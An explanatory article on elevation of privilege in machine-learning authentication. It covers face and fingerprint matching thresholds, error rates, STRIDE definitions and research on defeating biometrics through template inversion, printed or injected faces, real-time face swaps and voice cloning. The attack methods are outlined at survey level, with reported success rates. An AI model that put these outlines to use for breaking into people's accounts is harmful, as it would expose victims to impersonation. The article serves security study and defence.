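# Elevation of Privilege in Machine-Learning Authentication

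## How a learned authenticator decides who gets in

Elevation of privilege, also called privilege escalation, means gaining rights on a computer system that its access policy does not give you. The familiar ways to do this are to use a stolen password or exploit a faulty permission check. Many phones, laptops and online services now also admit people when a trained model recognises a face, a fingerprint or a habit of use. An attacker who can make the model give a wrong answer needs neither a stolen password nor a faulty permission check.

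A learned authenticator performs authentication, which means establishing who a user is. Authorization, which means deciding what an identified user may do, generally follows authentication, as Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Data Security*.

A password check tests whether two strings match exactly, but a learned authenticator compares two measurements that almost never do, so someone has to choose how much difference to accept. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies, give this as one reason for allowing biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone.

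### The kinds in use in 2025 and 2026

Apple, Microsoft and Google all support face and fingerprint recognition on their platforms. A chapter of Apple's January security guide covers Face ID, Touch ID (fingerprints) and Optic ID, which reads the iris of a person wearing a Vision Pro headset (Apple, 2026). Microsoft's Windows Hello offers face and fingerprint sign-in to Windows PCs, and extends it to apps and websites through passkeys, cryptographic keys that replace passwords. An August 2026 update added support for external fingerprint readers to Enhanced Sign-in Security, the hardened version of Windows Hello, according to Windows Central's *Windows Hello vs. Enhanced Sign‑in Security*. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats* explained in May 2025 that Android devices need outside testers to measure how often their biometrics accept a fake.

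Voice is less accepted as a biometric. NIST's 2025 guidelines forbid the agencies they cover from using voice comparison, although a July 2024 version of Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* uses voice unlock as its running example.

NIST also counts typing patterns, mouse movements, gait and the angle at which someone holds a phone as biometrics, so agencies may use them on the same terms as a face. Login-risk scoring is based on the circumstances of a login rather than the person's body. The guidelines let a service compare the network address, location, timing of requests and browser details with the user's normal pattern, as one way to keep an attacker from locking the user out through repeated failed attempts. This shows only that both methods are permitted, not how many agencies use them, and a risk score need not come from a trained model.

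### One login, from sensor to session

Apple's *Biometric security* describes what happens when someone picks up an iPhone with Face ID. The camera looks for a face, and the phone checks that the eyes are open and directed at the device. The camera then projects and reads thousands of infrared dots to produce a depth map of the face, along with a flat infrared image.

A mask or a replayed recording might produce a plausible capture too, so the system also has to check that a live person is present. NIST calls this presentation attack detection, though the everyday term is "liveness check". Face ID randomises the sequence of its captures and projects a device-specific pattern, which makes a prepared recording hard to pass off. It also uses neural networks to detect spoofs. Windows Hello relies partly on a near-infrared camera, which, according to Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication*,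 does not pick up a face in a photograph or on an LCD screen. If the liveness check is itself a trained model, someone could corrupt its training data, as *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) demonstrated on public datasets.

The phone next digitally signs the captures and passes them to the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the hardware, which turns them into what Apple calls a mathematical representation, more generally known as an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers computed so that two samples from one person give similar lists. (The Windows 10 face algorithm first checked that the head was within 15 degrees of facing the screen, then built its list from thousands of samples of light and dark around landmarks such as the eyes and nose.) The Secure Enclave compares the new embedding with the template, which is the embedding or embeddings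 it stored when the owner enrolled. If the two are close enough, the phone unlocks.

After a match, what the session may do depends on the software around the matcher. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* explains that on PCs with the hardened version of Windows Hello, a successful match authorizes the use of cryptographic keys that sign the user in to an identity provider, applications and services. On that description, the keys work the same way after a borderline match as after a near-perfect one. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* lists operations that always need the passcode, including erasing the device, changing the passcode settings and installing configuration profiles. Someone who fools Face ID therefore gets less access than someone who learns the passcode.

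### Who can write data, and when

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) divides the life of a biometric system into four phases: development, enrolment, recognition and template update. The phases matter for security because different people can put data into the system in each one.

In development, the vendor trains the network. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, did this at Google with between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people. They trained on triplets: an anchor image *a*, a second image *p* of the same person, and an image *n* of someone else. Training adjusts the network *f* until, for as many triplets as possible,

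‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and α is a safety margin, which Schroff and colleagues set at 0.2. Two pictures of one person must be closer together than pictures of two different people by that margin. FaceNet's embeddings had 128 numbers and a length of 1, so the squared distance between two faces ranges from 0 (identical) to 4 (opposite ends of the sphere). In their example of a few faces under changing light and pose, a threshold of 1.1 sorted every pair correctly.

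The eventual user plays no part in training. The network learns a general space of faces and later maps a new person's face to a point in it. Only the vendor's engineers and, indirectly, whoever supplied the images can write data during training.

At enrolment the user presents a face or finger, and the system stores the resulting embeddings as the template. Anyone who reaches the enrolment screen can add one. Apple asks for the passcode before anyone can add a fingerprint, which keeps strangers out, but someone who knows the passcode could enrol their own finger. Software could also write a template. When Enhanced Sign-in Security is on, the camera writes face data into memory that ordinary Windows programs cannot reach, and the protected face algorithm generates the template there.

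During recognition, anyone who can reach the sensor can submit a sample. The system compares it with the template and, in the simplest case, keeps no data from the sample. Touch ID, for example, holds the raw scan in encrypted memory during the analysis, then discards it.

Many systems update the template with recent samples because faces age, beards grow, and lighting varies. Optic ID does this after each successful authentication. Lovisotto and colleagues reported in 2019 that systems generally applied the same threshold to updating as to logging in, while Windows Hello asked for the PIN or password before an update. Without that extra check, anyone the system accepts, including an impostor, can also change the template.

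### The threshold

The decision itself fits on one line. Write *x* for the new sample, *t* for the template, *d* for the distance between two embeddings and τ for the threshold. The system accepts when

d(f(x), t) < τ

If the template holds several embeddings, the designer must define the distance from a sample to the template. Lovisotto and colleagues tried the distance to the average of the stored embeddings and the distance to the nearest one, among other rules. Some products compute a similarity score instead and accept a sample only if its score is above the threshold.

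Suppose the rightful user makes three attempts, at distances 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 from the template, and three strangers make one attempt each, at 0.95, 1.1 and 1.3. These numbers are invented, and a real test would need far more. The false reject rate (FRR) is the share of the rightful user's samples that the system rejects. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of other people's samples that it accepts.

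| Threshold | Genuine attempts rejected | Strangers accepted | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0% | 33% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the system rejects one in three of the user's attempts and accepts no strangers. At 1.0, it accepts all of the user's attempts but also accepts the stranger at 0.95. The equal error rate, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where FAR and FRR are equal. Here the EER is zero because a threshold of 0.92 separates the user's attempts from the strangers'. In larger samples, the two groups usually overlap. If the user's worst attempt had come out at 1.0 instead of 0.9, a threshold of 0.97 would have rejected it and accepted the nearest stranger, for an EER of 33%.

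The EER is useful for comparing models because it reduces each to one number. Lovisotto and colleagues measured it for three face networks, using 100 people and more than 100,000 attempts. With the average-embedding rule, a FaceNet model had an EER of 0.9% at a threshold of 0.959, and an older network, VGG16, had an EER of 2.2% at 0.590. Thresholds are therefore specific to a model, and a vendor who changes the network has to set a new one.

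Products do not normally run at the EER. An EER of 0.9% lets in about nine in a thousand samples from strangers, whereas Microsoft gives a FAR below one in 100,000 for its Windows 10 face algorithm and accepts that up to 5% of genuine attempts may fail. These figures come from different cameras and test data, so they are only roughly comparable. NIST explains that stricter thresholds are preferred because a wrongly rejected user can usually try again or use another method. The difference matters when reading attack research. Lovisotto and colleagues set their thresholds at the EER, so an attack that works in their tests faced an easier target than a strictly tuned product.

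### One template or many

Everything so far concerns verification, where the user claims an identity and the system compares one sample with that person's template. In a one-to-many search, there is no claimed identity, so the system looks through all its templates for a match. Schroff and colleagues describe the first task as "is this the same person" and the second as "who is this person".

Searching more templates gives a stranger more chances of a false match. If each comparison has an independent probability *p* of a false match, the chance of at least one among *N* templates is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to *Np* when *Np* is small. With a *p* of one in 100,000 and 10,000 people enrolled, the chance is about 9.5%. NIST (2021) therefore reports false positives in its one-to-many face tests as a function of both the threshold and the number of people enrolled.

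The effect occurs even on personal devices. Apple says the chance that a random person could unlock a device with Touch ID is less than one in 50,000 with one enrolled finger and as much as one in 10,000 with five. This is the fivefold increase that the formula predicts. Windows Hello makes its threshold stricter when several people have enrolled on one PC.

Large searches can still be accurate if each comparison is very strict. In September 2025, Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1-to-N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reported results with 1.6 million index-finger images from NIST's one-to-many fingerprint test, relaunched that year. An algorithm from the company Tech5 missed one true match in a thousand and returned false positives in at most one search in a thousand. By the same arithmetic, that requires fewer than one false match in a billion comparisons.

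### What the false accept rate leaves out

Microsoft describes the false acceptance rate (FAR) as the likelihood that a random user who gets hold of your device "will be recognized as you". Apple puts the likelihood for Face ID at less than one in a million for a random person, but says it is higher for twins, for siblings who look like the user and for children under 13. Such people may well live with the user, and Face ID could accept them even if they make no effort to imitate the user.

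Tests of the false acceptance rate (FAR) use what the standards call zero-effort impostors, people who present their own face or finger without trying to imitate anyone. NIST says the resulting rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". An attacker can choose which victim to resemble, bring a photograph or a recording, or change the input until the system accepts it.

There is also a geometric reason to distrust FAR. It counts only the points in embedding space where real strangers' samples land, but the classifier may accept a region that extends well beyond the rightful user's samples, into places where no test sample fell. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (2020) measured that region for 16 combinations of classifier and biometric. In nine of them, the share of the space that the system accepted was larger than its EER. An attacker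 who could bypass the sensor and submit random numbers directly could therefore often get in more easily than the published error rate implied. Adding artificial noise to the training data brought the accepted region below the false accept rate in 15 of the 16 cases. The attack also depends on bypassing the sensor, which a phone with a signed link between camera and matcher is built to prevent.

Google responded to the problem by measuring attacks separately, adding one rate for spoofs and another for impostors (Android Developers Blog, 2018). The spoof acceptance rate is the chance that the system accepts a copy of a genuine sample, such as a recording of the owner's voice. Android sorts biometrics into three classes of strength. All three must meet the same FAR, one in 50,000, so a buyer could not tell them apart by FAR alone. Spoofs may succeed up to 7% of the time in the strongest class,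 20% in the middle one and 30% in the weakest.

The second rate is the impostor acceptance rate, or IAR. Android uses the term for people who mimic the victim, for example by imitating their voice. Lovisotto and colleagues use it more broadly, for the share of one attacker's samples that the system accepts as the victim's. In the invented example, the FAR was zero with the threshold at 0.8. If one of the strangers returns wearing something that shifts their face towards the victim's, and three attempts produce distances of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.85, the two below the threshold succeed. This attacker's IAR is 67%, while the FAR measured on the original strangers is still zero.

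The FAR and IAR can differ widely even in a very large test. Suppose 100,000 strangers each make one attempt and one gets in. The FAR is one in 100,000, as good as the figure Microsoft gives. But if the system would accept that one person every time, that person's IAR is 100%.

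## What elevation of privilege means, and how it differs from impersonation

If a face matcher always accepts a stranger, he can use the device much as its owner does, and he has plainly impersonated the owner. Definitions differ on whether he has also elevated his privileges, as they already do for ordinary passwords.

### Privilege, authentication and authorization

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "privilege". NIST's glossary entry *privilege* collects definitions from several US government publications, which use the word in a wide sense and a narrow one. In the wide sense, a privilege is any right to access a restricted resource, so permission to read your own payslip counts. In the narrow sense, it is a special authorization given to particular users for operations that affect security, such as creating accounts. If you gain access to a colleague's payslips, you have gained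 a privilege only in the wide sense.

"Authorization" also has several meanings. NIST's *authorization* lists about a dozen definitions, which cover the permission itself, the process of checking that someone may do what they have requested, and a senior official's decision to let an information system operate. For a login, the relevant meaning is the checking of requests.

PortSwigger's web security guide *Access control vulnerabilities and privilege escalation* describes session management as a step between authentication and authorization in web applications. Session management identifies which later requests come from the user who logged in, so the permission check depends on both earlier steps. If authentication links a session to the wrong user, even a flawless permission check will apply that user's permissions.

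### STRIDE

Microsoft's STRIDE list puts impersonation and elevation of privilege in separate categories. The list dates from 1 April 1999, when Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published *The threats to our products* in Interface, an internal Microsoft journal. They wanted every product team to go through the list during design, before looking for flaws in the finished code. The memo was not public for more than a decade, according to Adam Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*.

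Shostack used to help Microsoft's teams with threat modelling, which means reviewing a design for the ways someone might attack it. His *STRIDE chart* (2007) pairs each category with the security property that it violates:

| Category | Shostack's definition | Property violated | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | "Impersonating something or someone else" | Authentication | Pretending to be microsoft.com |
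| Tampering | "Modifying data or code" | Integrity | Changing a packet as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | "Claiming to have not performed an action" | Non-repudiation | Denying that you sent an email |
| Information disclosure | "Exposing information to someone not authorized to see it" | Confidentiality | Publishing a customer list |
| Denial of service | "Deny or degrade service to users" | Availability | Crashing a website |
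| Elevation of privilege | "Gain capabilities without proper authorization" | Authorization | Going from limited user to administrator |

(The property in the first row also goes by the name of authenticity.)

In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues describe how Microsoft used the list. A team draws the system as a diagram, then checks each part for the threats that apply to it. Stored data and data in transit face tampering, disclosure and denial of service. People and outside systems face only spoofing and repudiation. All six categories apply to running programs, and elevation applies only to them. An authenticator is a program, whether or not it contains a trained model, so a team following this method would check it for both spoofing and elevation.

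The wording of the categories has varied. In 1999 Kohnfelder and Garg explained spoofing mainly as obtaining a user's personal information, or something else that lets the attacker replay the login. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats* similarly describes it as illegally obtaining and then using someone else's authentication information, such as a username and password. Shostack's definition is broader. A stranger who gets into a phone with his own undisguised face fits it well enough, even though he has used only his own information.

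STRIDE is still taught, and learning it is the first objective of *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a university course chapter.

### A higher role, or only rights you were not given

The differences in wording matter more for elevation. The Threat Modeling Tool's description keeps the opening of the 1999 memo almost unchanged: an unprivileged user gains privileged access, and with it enough power to compromise or destroy the entire system. Under this definition, the attacker has to reach a higher role. Kohnfelder and Garg therefore wrote that the Windows 9x systems, which ran everything in privileged mode, could not suffer elevation of privilege because they had no distinction between privileged and unprivileged.

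*Privilege Escalation*, an entry in a catalogue of attackers' goals by the US non-profit MITRE, defines the aim as gaining "higher-level permissions". These permissions can be modest. MITRE's examples include full control of the machine, but also ordinary user accounts that can reach one particular system or perform one particular function.

Other definitions do not require a higher role. Shostack's covers any capability gained without proper authorization. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Elevation of Privilege (STRIDE)* page gives the example of an attacker who turns "read only" permission into permission to read and write, which need not involve a change of role. Kohnfelder and Garg did not always keep to the narrow definition. They also listed spoofing an identity to reach otherwise unavailable resources under elevation, so a writer can cite their memo for either view.

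Web security distinguishes vertical from horizontal privilege escalation. In vertical escalation, as PortSwigger defines it, a user reaches functions that belong to a more powerful type of user, for example when a non-administrator opens the page for deleting accounts. In horizontal escalation, a user reaches another user's resources of the same kind as their own. A bank customer might change the account number in a web address and see a different customer's transactions. A definition of elevation of privilege that requires a higher role covers only vertical escalation. However, horizontal escalation can lead to vertical escalation if the other user is an administrator whose account page reveals a password or lets the attacker change it.

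Authentication bypass means getting into an account without passing its login check. The term describes how the attacker got in, whereas "vertical" and "horizontal" compare the attacker's rights before and after. Someone who had no account is hard to place on that scale, unless an anonymous visitor counts as the lowest level of user. Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, STRIDE* (2007) takes that approach. Its example of elevation is an attacker who goes from anonymous to local user through a buffer overflow (a memory error that can let an attacker run code) in a component that faces the internet.

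### Four attacks on a password system

A payroll program might have two clerks, Ana and Ben, and an administrator, Carla. Each clerk is allowed to see the records of one department. Carla is allowed to see everything and create accounts.

| Attack | Elevation if it requires a higher role? | Elevation if it requires only rights the policy did not give? | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben uses Ana's stolen password | No | Yes | Authentication |
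| Ben uses Carla's stolen password | Yes | Yes | Authentication |
| Ben changes the role field of his own account | Yes | Yes | Authorization |
| A bug lets an outsider into an account with no password | Depends on the account | Yes | Authentication |

When Ben logs in as his colleague Ana with her password, the program accepts the password and shows him Ana's department, which Ana is allowed to see. Only authentication has gone wrong, and the attack is spoofing under any of Microsoft's wordings. It is not elevation of privilege if elevation requires a higher role, because Ana and Ben are both clerks. It is elevation by Shostack's definition, because Ben now has capabilities that nobody authorized him to have. PortSwigger's term for this is horizontal privilege escalation.

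That answer assumes that the access policy is about people. NIST's definitions of privilege refer to an "entity" or a "subject", which could be Ben or the account he is using. Ben has exceeded his own rights, but Ana's account has done only what it was always allowed to do, so an audit of its permissions alone would find nothing wrong. For studying authentication, it seems better to interpret the policy as being about people, since the purpose of a login is to connect a person with an account. The drawback is that every successful impersonation that yields new rights then also counts as elevation, so the term no longer identifies which check failed.

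If Ben instead steals the password of Carla, an administrator, he is an unprivileged user who has gained privileged access, which fits both the Threat Modeling Tool's wording and the broader definitions. Microsoft's training page *Elevation of privilege* includes finding and using privileged accounts among its examples of elevation, and notes that attackers combine this with spoofing. Hernan and colleagues, writing about the same method, label pretending to be the administrator as spoofing, then discuss what the impostor could do next, such as shutting down the system. I would not call this a contradiction, but two Microsoft documents can put one incident under different headings. If the subject of the policy is the account, even this theft is not elevation, because Carla's account has gained no new right.

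Some web applications determine a user's role at login and store it where the user can change it, such as in a cookie or a hidden form field. Ben logs in under his own name and changes "clerk" to "administrator", and the program acts on the new value. He has not impersonated anyone, and authentication has worked correctly. Authorization has failed because the program relied on a value Ben controlled. Both the narrow and the broad definitions count this as elevation, and so does the reading about accounts, since Ben's account now has rights it lacked before.

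Suppose a programming error lets anyone on the internet open a session as Ana without entering a password. The intruder has stolen no credentials, so the Threat Modeling Tool's description of spoofing fits badly. Kohnfelder and Garg's description fits better because it includes "subversion of secure logon mechanism". The intruder also has capabilities without authorization, which makes this elevation by Shostack's definition. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a list of common web-application risks, also classed it as elevation in the list's 2021 edition, where openIMIS's copy of the relevant entry, *OWASP A01:2021*, includes "Acting as a user without being logged in" as a form of elevation.

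If elevation requires a higher role, whether the bug counts as elevation depends on which account it opens. Opening Carla's account would certainly count. Opening Ana's would count only if a clerk has a higher role than an anonymous visitor, as a clerk would by Microsoft's reasoning about the buffer overflow.

### Sorting by method and sorting by result

Sorting the attacks by method puts the two stolen passwords together, because Ben did the same thing both times, and the edited role field in another category. Sorting by result groups Carla's password with the role field, since both attacks give Ben an administrator's rights, and separates Ana's password from them.

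STRIDE classifies some threats by what the attacker does and others by what results. Spoofing and tampering are mostly actions, whereas information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege are mostly results. Kohnfelder and Garg seem to have intended a more consistent list. They defined a threat as a potential occurrence with an undesirable effect on the system, and an attack as the action someone takes to bring it about, so a list of threats would contain only effects. But their entry for spoofing includes the successful use of false credentials, which is a method, and they note under tampering that elevation can make tampering possible.

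Microsoft conceded in 2007 that STRIDE is "not a rigorous classification mechanism" and that its categories overlap a great deal. Hernan and colleagues describe an attacker who removes a computer from the list of approved sales systems so that a salesperson can no longer register sales. They call this tampering, acknowledge that it could equally be denial of service, and advise readers not to worry about the terminology. That is reasonable advice for a design review, where recording a problem twice does little harm.

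The label matters more when someone has to choose a defence. A stricter permission check would not have stopped Ben from using Ana's password, because Ana had permission, and a stronger login would not have protected the role field. An impostor whom a face matcher accepts is much like Ben with a stolen password, although people who adapt STRIDE to machine learning disagree about whether some attacks on the model itself also violate authorization.

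MITRE deals with the problem by keeping causes and goals in separate catalogues. *CWE-269*, "Improper Privilege Management", last updated in April 2026, belongs to its catalogue of the underlying mistakes in software and hardware. MITRE discourages analysts from using this entry for real vulnerabilities, partly because they confuse it with privilege escalation. MITRE considers escalation a technical impact rather than a root cause, so an analyst should look for the mistake that allowed it.

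In one of MITRE's examples, a program lets help-desk operators reset forgotten passwords. The code checks that the requester is an operator or an administrator, but not whose password is being reset. An operator can therefore reset an administrator's password and take over the account. The root cause is a missing authorization check, but the operator gains the administrator's privileges (vertical escalation) by logging in as the administrator with a valid password. MITRE's label for the impact of such weaknesses, "Gain Privileges or Assume Identity", does not separate escalation from impersonation.

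## Access gained from stolen faces, voices and templates

In the payroll example, Ben got into Ana's account with her stolen password. If the program recognised faces instead, he would need an image that the model maps to a point near Ana's template. He could steal a photograph of her, rebuild her face from a stolen template, or download a picture she had posted. Any of these would give him Ana's rights.

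### What each kind of data allows

A stolen photograph, voice recording or fingerprint scan is a raw sample, and an attacker can use it without knowing anything about the model. The simplest method is to print the photograph or show it on a screen. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews earlier studies of such attacks, which reported success rates of over 90% with few exceptions. One algorithm that resisted them also rejected many genuine users at the same threshold. More accurate recognisers seem to be easier to fool this way, plausibly because a network that has learned to match faces despite bad lighting and poor cameras may also match them when they are printed on paper. The liveness check is meant to detect the paper or screen.

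Samples that the victim has made public work as well as stolen ones, and an attacker can get them without breaching a database. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which an animated face built from one photograph got past representative commercial liveness systems. Voice cloning often needs very little recorded speech, according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025).

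A stolen template is harder to use because it is a list of numbers and cannot be shown to a camera. An attacker who could reach the comparison step directly could submit the numbers as they are, but any other attacker has to turn them back into a face. *LBFTI* (2026) proposes a way to do this and assumes that the attacker got the template through a database leak, an insider or interception in transit.

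A leaked password stops working once the user changes it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiffMI* that nobody can reissue a face. The user can enrol again, but the new template comes from the same face, so an image made from the old template may still match the new one.

Wang and colleagues list several large leaks to show that the danger is real. The leaks include BioStar 2 in the UK, an incident at US Customs and Border Protection, a Shanghai police database with a billion records, and 500 gigabytes from a contractor for police and military recruitment in India. The list is evidence that such data leaks in bulk. It includes no case of someone using the data to log in as a victim, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a leak leads to a stolen account. Laboratory tests measure whether such a login is possible.

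### Rebuilding a face from its template

Template inversion uses a second network, *g*, that takes a template *t* and produces an image. The attacker trains *g* so that when the recogniser *f* processes the image, the result lies close to the original template:

f(g(t)) ≈ t

To do this, the attacker collects public photographs of other people and runs each photograph *x* through the recogniser to get its template. This provides as many pairs of photograph and template as the attacker wants. The network *g* then learns to go from template to photograph, and the attacker applies it to the stolen template. A typical training objective adds two errors together:

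‖x − g(t)‖² + ‖f(x) − f(g(t))‖²

The first term makes the rebuilt image resemble the photograph pixel by pixel, and the second makes the recogniser match both images to the same person. Training on the second term requires access to the inner workings of *f*. An attacker who can only submit images and read the templates can instead calculate that term with a different recogniser whose workings are public.

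The attack succeeds if the system accepts the rebuilt image, which need not be a perfect portrait.

In an early measurement of this attack, *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) rebuilt face images from the templates of a FaceNet model. They assumed that the attacker could query the model, perhaps by buying the vendor's software kit, but knew nothing about its internals or the victims. They trained their reconstruction network on public face photographs and many synthetic ones, then fed the rebuilt images straight into the recogniser as if a camera had captured them.

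Mai and colleagues tested the rebuilt images on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs from the internet, with the recogniser's threshold set at a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.1%. The recogniser accepted 95.20% of the images when it compared them with the photograph behind the stolen template, as it would if an attacker returned to the system that leaked. It accepted 58.05% when it compared them with a different photograph of the same person, which is roughly the situation if the user has enrolled again since the leak. On another collection, the figures were 73.76% and 38.39%.

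Later attackers could reuse an existing image generator instead of training one from scratch. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, started with a public diffusion model that generates realistic portraits from one recogniser's embeddings. They trained only a small three-layer network to translate the target system's embeddings into the kind the generator takes as input. Reconstructing one face then takes less than three seconds on a single graphics processor.

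Han and colleagues tested the faces on four recognisers other than the one whose embeddings had leaked. For 1,000 people who were not in the network's training data, the four accepted an average of 83.7% of the faces rebuilt from one model's embeddings and 77.2% of those rebuilt from another's. For the first model, acceptance ranged from 65.7% to 99.2% across the four recognisers. Without the translation step, the two averages were 7.5% and 6.2%.

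These are strong results for acceptance by a different system, but acceptance was easier than in Mai and colleagues' test because the threshold allowed a FAR of 1%, ten times as high. All the tests were digital, and the average fell to 63.3% when the embeddings came from small, low-resolution photographs.

Wang and colleagues avoid training a network for each target. They take a fixed face generator and adjust its random starting noise until the recogniser's embedding of the output matches the stolen one. They report success rates of 84% to 93% against systems designed to resist inversion. Stopping early helps, because once the match is better than any between two real photographs of one person, further adjustment tends to produce an image that is accepted only by the recogniser used to make it.

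### Acceptance by a different system

An attacker who wants to use a stolen template elsewhere may face two problems. The victim's other accounts may use a different recogniser, which is the case Han and colleagues tested. The attacker may also not know which recogniser produced the template.

Not knowing which recogniser produced a template is a much bigger obstacle. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, tested four recent inversion methods trained on templates from ArcFace, a widely used recogniser. At a FAR of 0.1%, between 98.8% and nearly 100% of the faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates passed. With templates from most other recognisers, about 0.1% passed, no better than strangers' faces. Each network arranges its embedding space differently, so an inverter trained on one network's templates usually can't rebuild a matching face from another's.

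Shen and colleagues' own attack can be used on a stolen template of unknown origin. It combines five inverters, one for each of five broad families of recogniser, and weights their outputs using a classifier's estimate of which family the template came from. On six recognisers not used in training, between 25% and 37% of the rebuilt faces passed, but only 15% to 17% did when compared with a different photograph of the victim.

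Once the attacker has a good image, however, it can fool recognisers that were not used to make it. In Han and colleagues' attack, the attacker could query the system that leaked the template, then targeted a different one. A company can make a stolen template much harder to read by keeping its recogniser out of attackers' hands, but this does not protect the victim once someone has rebuilt the face.

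### From a file to a face in front of a camera

Most inversion studies feed the rebuilt image directly to the recogniser. In *Comprehensive Vulnerability Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems to Template Inversion Attacks* (2023), Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also presented rebuilt faces to a camera. They rebuilt the faces in three dimensions from ArcFace templates and turned each head to the pose that best matched the template. They then displayed the result on an iPad or printed it on ordinary paper, and photographed it with three phones. The recognisers ran at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

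| Situation | Fed in as a file | Shown on a tablet | Printed on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same system, attacker knows its internals | 89.5% | 81.9–86.2% | 83.3–83.8% |
| Five other systems, attacker knows the internals of the one that leaked | 55.2–80.0% | 43.3–78.1% | 50.0–74.8% |
| Same system, attacker trains with a different model | 62.9% | 51.0–58.6% | 51.9–54.3% |

The ranges cover the three phones and, in the middle row, the five recognisers. Using a sheet of paper instead of a file lowered the attacker's acceptance rate by about six percentage points in the first row and about ten in the last, so the recogniser itself gives little protection against a printout. The table shows acceptance by the recogniser, and a liveness check might still catch the paper or the tablet.

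Stricter thresholds should help too, though researchers have tested this less. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier inversion attacks. Those measured at a false match rate of one in 1,000 succeeded 94% to 98% of the time, while the only one listed at one in 10,000 succeeded 73% of the time. The methods differ, so the threshold may not explain the whole drop. The high success rates above do not apply to the much stricter settings that Apple and Microsoft advertise for their devices.

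### Presentation and injection

A presentation attack puts something in front of the sensor, such as a printed face, a mask or a loudspeaker. An injection attack supplies data behind the sensor, for example through software that poses as a camera. A check that looks for the texture of paper or the glare of a screen will find neither in an injected video, because no camera filmed a physical fake. Defending against injection requires verifying that the data came from the real sensor, as Face ID does with signed captures.

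Presentation attacks and injection attacks have separate test standards. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* explains that a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection and complements ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. ETSI TS 119 461, which sets European requirements for remote identity proofing, now calls for independent injection tests. A vendor's certificate for presentation attack detection is therefore not evidence that its product can detect injection attacks.

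The same paper proposes using the phone's motion sensors as an extra signal. Someone taking a selfie moves the phone in a characteristic way, and an injected video has no matching movement unless the attacker also forges the sensor readings. The experiments used stand-ins for real attacks and were not a full CEN/TS 18099 evaluation, so they do not yet show how well this would work against a determined attacker.

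Many services ask the user to turn their head or make a gesture, which rules out a still photograph. An attacker can still comply by using a real-time face swap, in which software replaces their face with the victim's as they move. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested random gestures against current face-swap tools in 108 live sessions, some genuine and some attacks. Gestures improved detection overall over a static baseline, but the benefit depended on the attacker's set-up, and some gestures helped little or not at all. The attackers also took longer to satisfy the system, so a delay could be a warning sign.

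*Not All Challenges Are Equal* also mentions a fraud in which someone authorized a $25 million transfer after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The case makes live synthetic faces a practical concern, but the fake deceived a person rather than a face recogniser.

Cloned voices can reach a system by the same two routes. A recording of the victim can only repeat what the victim once said, so a system can defeat it by asking for a new phrase. This doesn't stop text-to-speech software, which can generate any sentence in the victim's voice, or voice conversion, which makes the attacker's own speech sound like the victim's.

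*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested three voice-cloning systems against a recent speaker recogniser with a FAR of 0.01%, and reports high success rates for all three. The clones' similarity scores averaged more than 0.55, while two genuine recordings of one speaker typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. Training the cloning models took less than two hours on one consumer graphics card. The results are good evidence that a very low FAR offers little protection against cloning, but a test on one recogniser cannot establish the paper's broader conclusion that voice systems used by millions of people are easy to compromise.

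Sound played through the air loses some detail before it reaches the microphone, but attacks can still work. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* lists a 2022 attack called PhyTalker that succeeded in 85% of targeted attempts over the air. PhyTalker adds short, specially designed sounds to live speech so that the recogniser identifies the speaker as someone else, without cloning the victim's voice.

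### Protecting the template

Websites protect stored passwords by hashing them, but hashing does not work for faces. A hash is a scrambled version of the password, and the website compares hashes at login. A small change in the input changes the whole hash, and two photographs of one face never give exactly the same embedding, so their hashes would have nothing in common. Ordinary encryption can protect a stored template, but as Mai and colleagues explain, the system has to decrypt the template before comparing it, so it must keep the key somewhere, and an attacker may be able to steal the decrypted template during a login. Some vendors deal with this by keeping both the template and the key in dedicated hardware, such as Apple's Secure Enclave.

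Template protection schemes are designed to transform embeddings into a form that the system can compare directly. Designers usually want three properties. Irreversibility means that nobody can recover the original embedding from the protected template. According to *Reversing the Irreversible* (2024), this is one of the main requirements of the international standard ISO/IEC 24745. Unlinkability means that nobody can tell whether protected templates in two databases belong to the same person. Renewability means that the operator can cancel a leaked template and issue a new one from the same face, which would be something like changing a password.

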